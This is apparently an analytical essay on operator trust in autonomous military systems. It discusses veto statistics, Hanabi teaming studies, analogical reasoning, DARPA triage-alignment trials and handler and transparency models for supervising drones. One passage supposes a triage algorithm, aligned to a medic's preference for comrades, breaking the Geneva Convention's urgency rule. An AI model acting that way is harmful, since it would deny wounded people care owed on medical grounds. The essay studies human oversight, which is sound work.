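Whether an operator should veto a surprising decision depends heavily on how often such decisions are faulty. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are faulty, and all 20 surprise the operator. Of the 980 sound decisions, 5 per cent, or 49, are also surprising. The operator then sees 69 surprising decisions, of which 29 per cent are faulty, compared with 2 per cent of all decisions. The operator is therefore right to treat surprise as a warning, even though most surprising decisions are sound.

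Suppose the operator vetoes all 69 and substitutes a safe, ordinary action each time. This prevents 20 faults but gives up the benefit of 49 good surprises. If *C* is the harm from a fault and *G* is the gain from a good surprise, the policy is worthwhile when 20*C* > 49*G*, so the harm must be about two and a half times the gain. A mid-air collision easily meets that condition. If engineers cut the number of faults from 20 to 2, the harm would have to be about 25 times the gain. Each surprise would look the same as before, so the operator could learn of the improvement only from the machine's record.

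These invented figures leave out faults that look normal. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, was watching for missiles and saw the symbol for an incoming missile. An operator who vetoes only what looks strange would miss such a fault.

The final step in the argument, that suspicious operators will veto the system, is partly a forecast. The test pilot expects that, without guidance, operators under the stress of combat will reject anything they do not understand. Researchers have used the card game Hanabi to observe how people treat a partner they cannot follow, though no lives are at stake in the game.

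### The Hanabi experiment

Siu and colleagues, most of them at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recruited 29 adults to play with two artificial partners, SmartBot and Other-Play, each the strongest available agent of its type. SmartBot follows hand-written rules that draw on common human conventions. Other-Play was trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, so the researchers expected people to prefer it and to score higher with it.

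After a practice game, each person played three games with one partner and three with the other. The researchers varied the order and did not tell players which partner was which. Players rated their partner after every game and compared the two at the end.

Scores with the two partners showed no statistically significant difference. The sample was too small to establish that the partners were equally good, but there was no sign that Other-Play lowered its teams' scores. In the final comparison, players still favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about preference, trust, understanding, reliability and skill. They were split only on which partner caused more mental workload.

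Some players preferred SmartBot despite scoring far higher with Other-Play. One scored 70 out of a possible 75 over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Two others did the same after scoring 57 and 68 with Other-Play and 28 and 48, respectively, with SmartBot. These three players are not typical, since each had reached 24 in a game with Other-Play, but a wish for higher scores cannot explain their choice.

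The 19 players who rated themselves as experienced judged Other-Play much more harshly than the 10 novices did, while the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Novices rated the two partners about the same, so MIT's news account of the study, *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, overstates the result when it says people "consistently hated" playing with the learned partner.

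The experts' reaction fits Klein's model, because they had the most knowledge that an unfamiliar partner could disrupt. Siu and colleagues saw further support in the scores, which rose significantly with experience in SmartBot games but not in Other-Play games. This evidence is weak, because the two correlations were close (0.25 and 0.19) and the researchers did not report a test of whether the difference was more than chance.

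Players could not veto a move or change partners, so the experiment did not measure reliance directly, but their comments suggest that some withdrew. When players reported a low mental workload with Other-Play, it was often because they had become frustrated and stopped trying to cooperate. After Other-Play had failed to act on several hints, one player said, "I don't know what the point is." The player who scored 70 almost certainly did not give up, however, so people can work well with a partner they dislike, at least for three games.

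After individual games, players' responses to the statement "I do not trust the agent" did not differ significantly between SmartBot and Other-Play. A difference appeared only when players compared the two side by side. The experiment gives good evidence that people preferred SmartBot, but less consistent evidence that they distrusted Other-Play.

### Later experiments

The same laboratory's 2025 study was much larger, with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the analysis used the last three. The researchers gave each agent a teamwork rating by adding up players' answers about teamwork, mutual understanding, trust, predictability and likely future performance.

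The later study did not clearly reproduce the clear preference for SmartBot that players had shown in 2021. SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable teamwork ratings, although Siu and colleagues present this as agreeing with past work. Most of the new participants came from a general pool of research volunteers, whereas most of the 2021 players considered themselves experienced at Hanabi. If the new, larger group contained more novices, the two results would be easier to reconcile.

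Players also gave some of their highest ratings to the Off-Belief agents, which learn by reinforcement but base their play on the information in the game instead of on private conventions. One of these agents also had the best average score of any agent tested when it played with a copy of itself. This counts against Ilachinski's claim that there is a fundamental trade-off between a system's performance and people's ability to understand how it achieves it. The evidence is limited to a card game and to players' own sense of what their partner was doing, but it shows that an agent can play well without baffling its partner.

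Apparent blunders seemed to matter more. Players could press a button when a partner's move looked questionable. In 43 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the card was known from the available information to be unplayable. In 13 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after a discard, the agent had thrown away a card known to be playable. These agents rarely make such moves when they play each other, so players seem to have been catching real errors, whereas the third premise would suggest that their check on the partner had simply failed.

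The remaining button presses are harder to interpret because they followed moves that were not blunders by either definition. Some of these moves may have been poor for other reasons, and others may have been good moves that the player misread. A study that sorted them would show directly how often people mistake a good but unexpected move for a fault.

The team's score correlated only weakly with how people rated their partner, at 0.20 after the researchers excluded an agent that moved at random. The variety of an agent's actions correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.30, with people preferring more variety. This does not show that they liked unpredictable partners. A good partner changes its moves to suit the game, while an agent that discarded a card on every turn would be perfectly predictable but useless.

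Attig and colleagues had 94 students play Hanabi with another person, with a rule-based agent derived from human play and with a learned agent. They expected the students to rate the person highest and the learned agent lowest, because the learned agent's style would be the hardest to interpret. They report in a preprint that both of their new questionnaires distinguished between partners of differing cooperative quality. However, the learned agent had trained with only one partner, and agents trained this way tend to make more mistakes and lose more games with other partners. A low rating might therefore reflect poor play as much as a strange style.

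### Strangeness or unpredictability

A machine can behave strangely and still be predictable. If a drone always takes an odd route around a hill, its operator will soon learn to expect it. A drone that flies much like a human pilot is hard to predict if it turns left one day and right the next in the same conditions.

The Hanabi experiments do not separate the two. SmartBot and Other-Play differed in how closely they followed human conventions, how they responded to hints and how they had acquired their style. Players who disliked Other-Play may have been reacting to any of these differences. A human partner who ignored hints would annoy people too. Players also had only three games to get used to an unfamiliar style, so a consistent one could still have seemed erratic. The 2025 study included a question about predictability, but the answer counted toward the same teamwork rating as trust.

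The evidence weakly suggests that unpredictability and apparent error are larger problems than non-human origin. The Off-Belief agents learned without copying people, yet people rated them highly, which would be surprising if a non-human origin were enough to put players off. But the agents used the information in the game literally, which may have looked familiar to human players and made the agents seem less strange.

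A better test would compare equally skilled agents with familiar and unfamiliar styles, making some of each kind consistent and others erratic. People would play with them long enough to learn their habits, and could override their moves. If unpredictability is what lowers trust, people should come to trust the consistent but unfamiliar agent as they learn to anticipate it. If they still override its good moves when they can predict them, the unfamiliar style is itself a barrier to trust.

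An operator can learn the habits of a strange but consistent machine, which may be easier for engineers to support than redesigning the machine to reason like a person. This works less well if the machine keeps changing. The Defense Science Board warned that a system that learns in service may drift away from its operator's expectations and surprise them during a mission. The operator might then have to learn the machine's habits again.

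## Reasoning by analogy from known situations to new ones

An operator who has learned how a machine behaves in one setting still has to judge how it will behave in another. People regularly make this judgement about human colleagues and are often right, because someone who has mastered a task can usually transfer much of the skill to a similar one. People do this partly by analogy, applying the structure of a known case to a new one. Reasoning by analogy differs from cognitive congruence, since a machine could work through familiar problems much as a person does and still transfer nothing to unfamiliar ones.

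### How an analogy works

Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) divides what people know about a situation into objects, their attributes, and the relations between them. To draw an analogy, people pair the objects in the known case with those in the new one, drop most of the attributes and try to keep the relations. They favour relations that belong to a connected system, especially a causal one.

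Her main example compares an atom to the solar system. People drop the sun's yellow colour because it is an attribute. They also drop the relation that the sun is hotter than the planets, because it doesn't help explain why the planets orbit. They keep the relation that the sun is more massive than the planets, which does help explain the orbits.

Suppose an officer remembers an ambush in which the enemy wrecked a bridge, a convoy of trucks stopped in front of it, and hidden troops opened fire. The officer now commands supply ships approaching a strait blocked by mines.

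| Known case | New case |
|---|---|
| Trucks | Supply ships |
| Wrecked bridge | Mines in the strait |
| The bridge stops the trucks | The mines stop the ships |
| Hidden troops nearby | Unknown |
| Stopping exposes the trucks to the troops | Unknown |

In Gentner's notation, the core of the known case is CAUSE [BLOCK (bridge, trucks), EXPOSE-TO (trucks, troops)]. Substituting the new objects gives CAUSE [BLOCK (mines, ships), EXPOSE-TO (ships, ?)], and the officer looks for missile launchers on the shore to fill the gap. The inference may be wrong, since the mines could be left over from an earlier war. Gentner (2025) explains in *Analogy* that people have to check such an inference against what they already know about the new case.

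Surface features can suggest the wrong comparison. A row of identical trucks parked by a similar bridge on a friendly base looks far more like the ambush than ships in a strait do, but nothing at the base blocks the trucks or exposes them to attack.

People often make this mistake when they search their memories. In a 2015 experiment that Gentner describes, Trench and Minervino asked people to argue a case using a comparison, and gave them scenarios that matched the plots of films they had seen. 70 per cent used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when only the underlying structure matched. Experts are better at recalling cases that share a structure, at least within their own field.

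### What experienced commanders recognise

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco expected experts to use analogy a great deal. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), they interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 demanding incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have chosen differently. At 127 of them, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that usually suited it.

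The interviewers asked about individual past incidents but found only three that had influenced a decision. In one case, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had fallen during a fire, and moved the crowd back. Klein and colleagues suspected that after hundreds of fires, memories of single fires merge into general patterns, which they called prototypes. They expected less experienced officers to rely more on particular cases.

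An expert also uses a prototype to predict what should happen next. One officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house grew very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but the researchers inferred that he had noticed that the fire didn't match the pattern he knew.

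The interviews relied on officers' memories, and the researchers had to infer some of the answers themselves. They offered their model as a source of hypotheses, not a proven account. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* later found a similar pattern among 31 experienced personnel working with the US Navy's Aegis air defence system, who used recognition to generate 95 per cent of their courses of action. It also relied on interviews about past incidents, so it shares some of the same weaknesses.

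Human experience has limits too. When a huge oil tank caught fire at a pumping station, the local fire chiefs had never dealt with anything like it. They struggled for two days to find a workable approach, then spent the third planning. The fire took a week to contain, largely with the help of consultants who had seen fires of that size. It would be unfair to expect a machine to succeed in every new situation when experts do not, but operators still have to contend with machines that may fail in situations a person would handle.

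### From a rectangular area to an irregular one

A pilot who can keep an aircraft inside a rectangular area can also keep it inside an L-shaped one. The CCA test pilot writing in War on the Rocks warns that the same may not be true of an autonomous agent. An agent trained for close air support (attacking enemies near friendly troops) in a rectangular area may adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in an area of another shape. This is the pilot's conjecture, not a test result, but simple geometry shows how it could happen.

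Suppose an agent trained in rectangular areas has learned one rule, which is to head for the centre of the area when the aircraft nears an edge. This always works in a rectangle, because a straight line between any two points inside a rectangle stays inside it. Now suppose the agent patrols a square with sides of 40 km, and commanders close off part of the north-east corner.

| Area | Centre, in km east and north of the south-west corner | Does the rule always work? |
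|---|---|---|
| Full square | 20, 20 | Yes |
| Square without a 20 × 20 km corner | 16.7, 16.7 | Yes |
| Square without a 30 × 30 km corner | 13.6, 13.6 | No |

The third area is an L with arms 10 km wide. Its centre, the point on which a flat sheet of that shape would balance, lies in the closed corner. An aircraft near the eastern end of the L would turn towards the centre and fly straight out of the area.

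The agent succeeded in the first two areas because a straight line to the centre never left the area. An operator could not have seen this by watching the patrols. Having seen the agent cope with a change of shape, the operator might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that it had learned to stay inside a boundary.

A longer record from the same kind of area would not help. After 300 independent patrols of rectangular areas without a fault, statisticians could say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate in such areas was below about 1 per cent, but they would have no such limit for L-shaped areas, where the rule might fail on the first patrol.

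A real agent may learn a better rule, particularly if its training includes many shapes. Engineers could also add a conventional program that checks each proposed course against the map and blocks any that crosses the boundary. That would solve this problem, but only because the designers had anticipated it.

Reasoning by analogy can also make operators too cautious. If the mission changes from close air support to strike but the area stays rectangular, an operator may expect trouble because the two missions demand different skills from a pilot. But the agent's task of staying inside the boundary has not changed. If a false analogy leads the operator to overtrust the agent in the L-shaped area and it fails there, the operator may then undertrust it in rectangular areas, where its record is still good.

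Zacharias and colleagues warn that people may credit a system with abilities it lacks when they cannot see how it works. They cite ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychoanalyst. It only matched patterns in what people typed and substituted words, yet it fooled many of them. A pilot could similarly make the mistake of assuming that an agent that flies well has a general understanding of airspace, because people who fly well usually do.

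The test pilot proposes classifying work by what is hard for the agent, using tasks such as avoiding airspace boundaries or timing a weapon's release. Operators would then compare the inputs they expect that day with those in the agent's training. This is better than relying on mission names, but somebody still has to decide which differences matter. A warning about every non-rectangular area would have flagged both the second and third patrol areas above, although the agent could handle the second.

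### How far machines lack the ability

Zacharias and colleagues wrote in 2019 that systems built on hand-written rules coped badly with situations their designers had not anticipated, and that systems that learned from data had little ability to reason and could not take context into account. The researchers looked ahead to a generation of systems that would learn and reason as they met new tasks, even when they had only a few examples.

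In 1989, Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner published the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that implemented Gentner's theory of analogy, so the claim that machines cannot reason by analogy was already too broad. But such a program needs situations described as objects and relations. A drone would first have to produce that description from its sensor data, identifying what was blocking or threatening what, and a mistake there would spoil the analogy.

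Large language models revived the question because they can attempt analogy problems in ordinary text. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave some of these problems to people and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. GPT-3 did well, which suggested that the ability had emerged from training on text without anyone programming it. Lewis and Mitchell replied in 2024 with similar problems that were not in the training data. Gentner reports that people did substantially better on these than GPT-3 and its successor GPT-4, and she thinks this undermines the claim of true analogical reasoning.

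The second test is more relevant to an operator, because combat will produce cases that no training set contains. But the dispute is now mainly of historical interest, since the models tested are several generations old and their failures are poor evidence of what the best current models can do.

Success by a large general model would also be weak evidence about the software on a drone. Large models run on powerful computers in data centres, while an aircraft has limited space, electrical power and cooling. A drone could consult a remote model by radio, but an enemy may jam the link, and the answer may arrive too late. A general model also learns from text on many subjects, whereas a flight agent may have practised only a few tasks in a simulator. The drone must also turn in time, which solving a written puzzle does not test. Expecting a drone to reason by analogy because a chatbot can would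 repeat the mistake about the patrol areas, since the two may have little in common beyond the label "AI".

### Case-based reasoning

Engineers can also build reasoning from past cases directly into a system. *Case-based reasoning* (Leake, 1994) describes systems that solve a new problem by retrieving relevant earlier cases and adapting their solutions. A typical system then stores the result for later use. The method attracted military interest early, and DARPA sponsored the first workshop on it in 1988.

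Retrieval can fail for the same reason human memory does. Suppose a planning system needs a route for an L-shaped area and has two past patrols on file.

| Feature | New area | Patrol A | Patrol B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | L | Rectangle | L |
| Width | 40 km | 40 km | 15 km |
| Terrain | Hills | Hills | Desert |
| Home base | North | North | South |

A program that counts matching features will choose Patrol A by three to one, although Patrol B has the more useful route. It will choose Patrol B only if its designers give shape more weight than the other three features combined, which requires them to know beforehand that shape matters.

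Adapting the old solution can be harder still. Klein and colleagues interviewed a commander who had to secure a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. He rejected two standard rescue devices and decided to use a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders. The belt fits sturdy people in heavy coats, and she slipped through it. Luckily, a crew below caught her. The solution failed because of her build, an attribute that might seem irrelevant to the analogy.

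Despite these weaknesses, a case-based system can let the operator check the analogy by displaying the earlier patrol beside the new one and marking the differences. An operator who sees a rectangular patrol used as the model for an L-shaped one has a specific reason to object. If no stored case is close, the poor match can itself serve as a warning.

Klein and colleagues predicted that under time pressure, aids that help people understand the situation would improve their performance, while aids that merely offer options would go unused or make it worse. A well-chosen past case could help operators understand the situation. But the experts they studied seldom thought of individual cases, so the display may be more useful to novices, who have fewer patterns to draw on. Novices may also be more easily persuaded by a case that only looks similar. A good trial of whether the display improves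 decisions would include some misleading matches and record whether operators at each level of experience rejected them.

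## Matching the machine's reasoning to the operator's, or working with the difference

When a machine reasons differently from its operator (low cognitive congruence), designers can either make it decide more as the operator would or leave its reasoning alone and change the operator's job. Researchers have run more experiments on the first approach, many of them in a US programme on battlefield medicine.

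### The appeal of a like-minded machine

In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that when stakes are high, some people will let an AI stand in for them only if it reasons as they would with enough time and information. They asked 150 people in the United States to choose between three imaginary systems of equal accuracy. One could not explain its decisions. Another explained them accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way. The third explained them accurately and reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. A statistically significant majority preferred the third system in 5 of 16 domains, including military targeting.

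Two of the systems gave equally good explanations, so transparency alone cannot account for the preference. The wording may have contributed to it, since "thoughtful" and "informed" sound more attractive than "foreign". The respondents were also members of the public imagining a choice, whereas an operator works with a real machine and seldom knows that two systems are equally accurate.

### In the Moment

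DARPA's In the Moment programme studies decisions on which experts disagree because no single answer is right. DARPA (2022) planned to start with triage in small military units, where medics decide whom to treat first. It wanted a numerical score of how closely an algorithm aligned with a person, and wanted that score to predict the person's trust.

Researchers first needed to know how medics' priorities differ. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) took its attributes from earlier literature and interviews with triage experts. There were six, which *ALIGN* (2025) lists as protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe later tests with four:

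- Merit focus is how far a medic considers patients' moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far a medic favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit.
- Personal safety is how far a medic puts their own safety first when in danger.
- Search or stay is how far a medic favours looking for more casualties over treating the present ones.

The software company Kitware builds algorithms that researchers can set to a chosen profile. Its researchers Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, explain the method:

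1. The researchers set a target, which is a number from 0 to 1 for each attribute.
2. For each attribute, they give a language model the scenario, the possible choices, a definition of the attribute and five similar examples with scores.
3. The model writes a short rationale and scores every choice on that attribute. It can do this several times, and the program averages the scores.
4. The program picks the choice whose scores lie closest to the target.

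Adams and colleagues tested the method on everyday moral questions and on ratings of chatbot answers. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes using the same approach for triage.

Suppose a medic can treat either a blameless civilian or a soldier from the medic's own unit who caused the accident. Medic 1 has targets of 0.8 for merit and 0.3 for affiliation, while Medic 2 has targets of 0.3 for merit and 0.7 for affiliation. The figures are invented.

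| Choice | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from Medic 1 | Distance from Medic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the civilian | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Treat the soldier | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.22 |

The first distance, for example, is √((0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.1 − 0.3)²), or about 0.22. The program would treat the civilian first on behalf of Medic 1 and the soldier first on behalf of Medic 2, without retraining the language model.

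The match can be coarse. If there is only one attribute and the two choices score 0 and 1, every target above 0.5 leads to the same decision, so the method would not distinguish a medic with a target of 0.55 from one with a target of 0.95. The method also matches a medic's priorities more than their way of thinking. An experienced medic may recognise what to do at once, as Klein's fire officers did, while the program scores each choice and compares distances to the target.

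### Testing trust and delegation

McVay and colleagues, who include the programme's evaluation team, recruited 75 US military medical personnel, mostly combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured each participant's attributes using triage dilemmas. They then showed the participant decisions by an aligned algorithm, a misaligned one and a baseline with no target, and asked how much the participant trusted each decision-maker.

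Participants trusted an algorithm more when its decisions aligned better with their own, but the effect was small. It was equivalent to a correlation of 0.22 when the researchers tested one attribute and 0.23 when they tested several together, which is about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either the aligned algorithm or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. Even a slight advantage in trust can produce a preference this strong if it is consistent.

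Kitware has described the programme's goal for delegation in two ways, both as an increase from 60 to 85 per cent. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the figure is the preference for aligned over baseline algorithms. In Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), it is the share of human decisions delegated to AI. The result supports only the first version, because a forced choice between two algorithms does not show whether a medic would rather keep the decision. This matters because the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, aims to delegate decisions with the human "off the loop", meaning that nobody supervises the machine.

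*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, describes an October 2025 trial in which British researchers used the programme's methods. Participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose priorities either aligned with theirs or did not, and learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Withholding this separates the effect of shared priorities from people's attitudes to machines, but it leaves open whether participants would have delegated as readily if they had known. Dstl gave no results.

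Since the dilemmas had no right answers, neither trial could show whether the participants' trust was calibrated. A medic might trust an algorithm because its priorities matched their own, even if it was bad at recognising a collapsed lung.

A close match may also matter more for some attributes than for others. Keswani and colleagues describe research in which medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured their own group.

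An algorithm should not copy every priority its operator holds. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat the wounded. An algorithm aligned to a medic who favours comrades could break that rule while earning the medic's trust. In an example from Kitware (2025), the baseline algorithm treats Patient A because of a more urgent abdominal wound, while the aligned algorithm chooses Patient B. Designers would need to set some limits that no user's profile could override.

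### Agents that imitate people

Engineers can also train an agent on records of what people did, so that it learns to predict a person's choice in each situation and then makes that choice. With this method, engineers don't need to specify which attributes matter, but an agent can reproduce people's choices without reproducing their reasons.

According to Keswani and colleagues, many models of human preferences assume that people add up weighted factors, but many decision-makers interviewed by researchers used rules with thresholds. Suppose a commander never approves a strike with civilians within 100 metres. A model that weighs the risk to civilians against the value of the target might fit every decision on record, yet still approve a strike beside a crowded building because the target was unusually valuable.

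A program that imitates a person can also serve as a training partner. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* describes a Hanabi agent whose developer first built a program that copied his or her own play. The agent trained with this program, starting from human-like play and then trying variations that raised the pair's score. It averaged 16.5 with people it had not played before. An earlier study reported a similar score of 15.8 for Other-Play, but the studies used different players, so the comparison does not establish that the new method is better. The result shows that an agent can learn to work with people without playing exactly as they do.

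Imitating human pilots closely could waste some of the advantages of an uncrewed aircraft. Pilots' tactics reflect the need to bring the pilot home, whereas a commander may be willing to lose a drone. A collaborative combat aircraft that copied those tactics would be easier for a pilot to anticipate, but it might be more cautious than it needs to be.

### The value of a second opinion

Suppose an operator and a machine each judge whether a radar contact is hostile, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. In 100 cases, the operator makes 10 errors. If the machine's errors are independent of the operator's, it disagrees with the operator on 9 of those 10, but if it copies the operator's reasoning exactly, it repeats them all. Matching the machine's reasoning to the operator's may therefore win the operator's trust while removing the benefit of a second opinion.

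| Operator errors that the machine repeats | Disagreements in 100 cases | Accuracy when they agree | Accuracy if the operator settles every disagreement correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (independent errors) | 18 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 5 in 10 | 10 | 94.4% | 95% |
| 10 in 10 (exact copy) | 0 | 90% | 90% |

The independent machine also disagrees in 9 cases where the operator is right. Each disagreement is a warning that one of them is wrong but does not show which. If the operator settles a fraction *q* of the disagreements correctly, overall accuracy is 81 + 18*q* per cent. Guessing leaves it at 90 per cent, while settling four in five correctly raises it to 95.4 per cent. To do better than guessing, the operator needs time and further evidence, such as data from another sensor.

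A fixed rule lets an operator use the machine's second opinion even when there is no time to investigate disagreements. Suppose operator and machine each correctly identify 90 per cent of friendly contacts and 90 per cent of hostile ones, their errors are independent, and a battery fires only if both judge a contact hostile. It would fire on 1 per cent of friendly contacts instead of the 10 per cent with either alone, but it would fail to fire on 19 per cent of hostile ones instead of 10 per cent. If the machine always made the same judgements as the operator, both figures would stay at 10 per cent. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on which error does more harm.

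A person's errors and a machine's are seldom fully independent. Jamming or a poor sensor picture can mislead both, however differently they reason. Keswani and colleagues accept that an AI with a different approach can catch errors people miss, but cite evidence that such differences do not always improve the team's performance.

A machine can also reason like its operator without copying every mistake. Keswani and colleagues imagine a physician who wants an AI to decide as the physician would when calm and rested. Such a system could catch errors caused by fatigue or haste, though it would repeat any misconception the physician holds even when rested.

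*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a decision to delegate should weigh three distinct things: the AI's values, its accuracy and the range of actions open to it. This suggests a compromise between the two design responses. A machine could share a commander's view of how much risk to civilians is acceptable, yet identify aircraft in a very different way from a person. In the Moment mainly concerns priorities, whereas the case for a second opinion is strongest on questions of fact, which have one right answer that someone can eventually check.

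### The operator as handler

If the machine reasons differently from the operator, the operator needs another basis for judging when to rely on it. Wood argues that familiarity matters more than transparency. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Tank commanders can likewise sense that something is wrong with a vehicle before they can say what. Wood accepts that familiarity doesn't always make owners better at predicting their animals, so the machine's handlers would also need some technical knowledge.

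Handlers would also need to know how the machine learned its task. A Labrador trained for hunting and one trained to guide a blind person will both fetch an object, but the first will bolt towards it while the second will put its owner's safety first. Wood therefore wants handlers to be involved from the machine's training onwards and to try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order a strike, but the handler would have to halt it if using the machine would put civilians in too much danger. After a mission, the handler would help technicians find the causes of any failure and have a say in retraining.

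Wood also notes where the analogy with dogs fails. Networked machines can spread one fault across many vehicles. A dog may make a mistake out of fear or frenzy, while a machine may fail because of a programming error, electronic warfare or corrupted training data, so the machine's handler has to look for different warning signs. A dog can also show sincerity, and it is unclear how a machine could.

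Handlers' attachment to machines is another problem, because a military may want to sacrifice a machine to protect people. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests pairing handlers with the software instead of a particular vehicle, so that they would not lose a partner when they lose an aircraft. But he also wants handlers to regard the machine as a collaborator, whether or not it is an agent. He admits that the problem of balancing bonding and detachment may have no final solution.

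A dog's habits change gradually, but a software update can change a machine's behaviour overnight and make its handler's familiarity with it out of date. Wood's comparison does not address this problem. After each major update, commanders could treat the machine as a new animal and have handlers work with it before a mission. This would protect against misplaced confidence, but it would delay improvements, including urgent fixes.

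The model could also make operators responsible for faults introduced by designers or trainers. Wood replies that allowing for possible mistakes is a core part of a handler's job. But a handler as rushed and poorly informed as the Patriot crew in Kuwait would take the blame for a decision that others had effectively made.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use human subordinates instead of animals as their model for machines. They argue that as machines become more autonomous, the human role moves from control to command. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose and acceptable risk of an operation, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Mission command depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem, and Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can follow several of its principles only in some contexts. The handler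 model requires less of a machine, since a handler doesn't expect a dog to understand the purpose of a mission.

### A manual for supervising agents

In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026), the CCA test pilot who overrode an unexpected turn, also compares his work to a dog handler's, but he gives less weight to intuition. He has reviewed the three volumes of CCA operating manuals drafted by Air Combat Command, but he says operators still have no guidance on how to judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken". He proposes an "agent manual" to provide it.

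The manual would classify tasks by how difficult they are for the agent instead of by type of mission, and give the probability that the agent will behave in a certain way under given conditions. Simulators would supply much of the data for a "heatmap" of the agent's reliability on different tasks.

The manual's difficulty ratings would also account for the demands on the operator's attention. According to Search, one person can manage only one drone while landing it with a joystick, but potentially hundreds on patrol in fixed areas. Suppose a fighter pilot can send one order every five minutes. A patrol that needs an order every ten minutes is manageable, but an escort task that needs one every 30 seconds requires ten times as many orders as the pilot can send. The manual would rate the escort task as more difficult, even if the drone could fly every manoeuvre involved.

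Search rejects three alternatives. Senior leaders could tell units how to use the aircraft, but he thinks the people who fight with the aircraft should decide what is valuable. Each aircraft's manual could tell crews to expect the unexpected, but that is too vague to help. The Pentagon could amend Directive 3000.09, but the directive is too general to detail how one software component behaves. Because all CCA variants share a core of autonomy software, he argues that a single manual could cover them all and pass on updates faster than separate manuals.

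Better data could help an operator decide when to override a surprising action. For each task, a manual could give the proportion of surprising decisions that proved faulty in tests. The operator in the earlier example could not work this out from the surprises alone.

Collecting enough data would be hard. Suppose the manual covered ten tasks in five kinds of airspace, with five levels of sensor quality and four levels of operator attention. If each of the 1,000 combinations needed 300 faultless trials, like the patrols in the earlier example, the total would be 300,000 trials, and a major software update might require repeating them. Simulators could run that many, but flight tests could check only a small sample.

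Search says that even with good figures, operators should judge how well the training conditions, including the quality of the sensor data, match live combat. That judgement still needs human expertise, so the manual could not entirely replace a handler's experience.

A single set of figures is also unlikely to cover every aircraft. Wood observes that a crow and a Labrador may both be clever, but their bodies limit what each can do. Similarly, software that keeps an agile drone inside a boundary may fail in one that needs more room to turn. A common manual could define the tasks and how to rate them, but each aircraft would need its own test results.

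A pilot with only seconds to act will not look up a probability. According to Search, instructors would use the manual to teach operators to make such decisions instinctively.

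## Showing the operator what the machine is doing and why

The agent manual that Search proposes would prepare operators before a mission, but they also need to know what the machine is doing during it. The Defense Science Board wanted designers to make it easy for people to tell whether a deployed system is working reliably and within its "envelope of competence". Designers try to do this through transparency, the degree to which an operator can see and understand the system's state, aims, reasoning and expected results.

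### Transparency and related terms

"Transparency" has two opposite meanings, which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". In remote control, a transparent system is one the operator hardly notices, so that someone working a distant robot arm feels as if they were handling the object directly. The supervisor of an autonomous system instead needs to see the machine's workings.

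Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that researchers also disagree about whether transparency is something the machine provides or something the operator understands. The difference matters in testing, because designers can add information to a screen without improving the operator's understanding.

The Defense Science Board grouped observability, predictability and directability together, but a system can have one without the others on a single flight. It can also offer traceability without explanation, or the reverse. Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back to the data, assumptions and steps behind it, while an explanation is a reason given to the operator for a particular output. Suppose a pilot sends a drone to photograph a bridge, and halfway there it turns east around a hill.

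| Property | On this flight |
|---|---|
| Observability | Yes: the display shows the drone's position, heading and fuel |
| Predictability | No: the turn came without warning |
| Directability | Yes: the pilot can order it back to its route |
| Traceability | Yes: engineers can replay the drone's records after it lands |
| Explanation | Yes, but a false one: the display reads "Avoiding radar", when the drone was avoiding cloud |

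The false reason could come from a separate program that labels each turn with its most common cause. The drone's transparency is poor because the pilot can see what it is doing but not why. Another drone that flies the same loop every day in radio silence is predictable, but the pilot can neither observe nor direct it.

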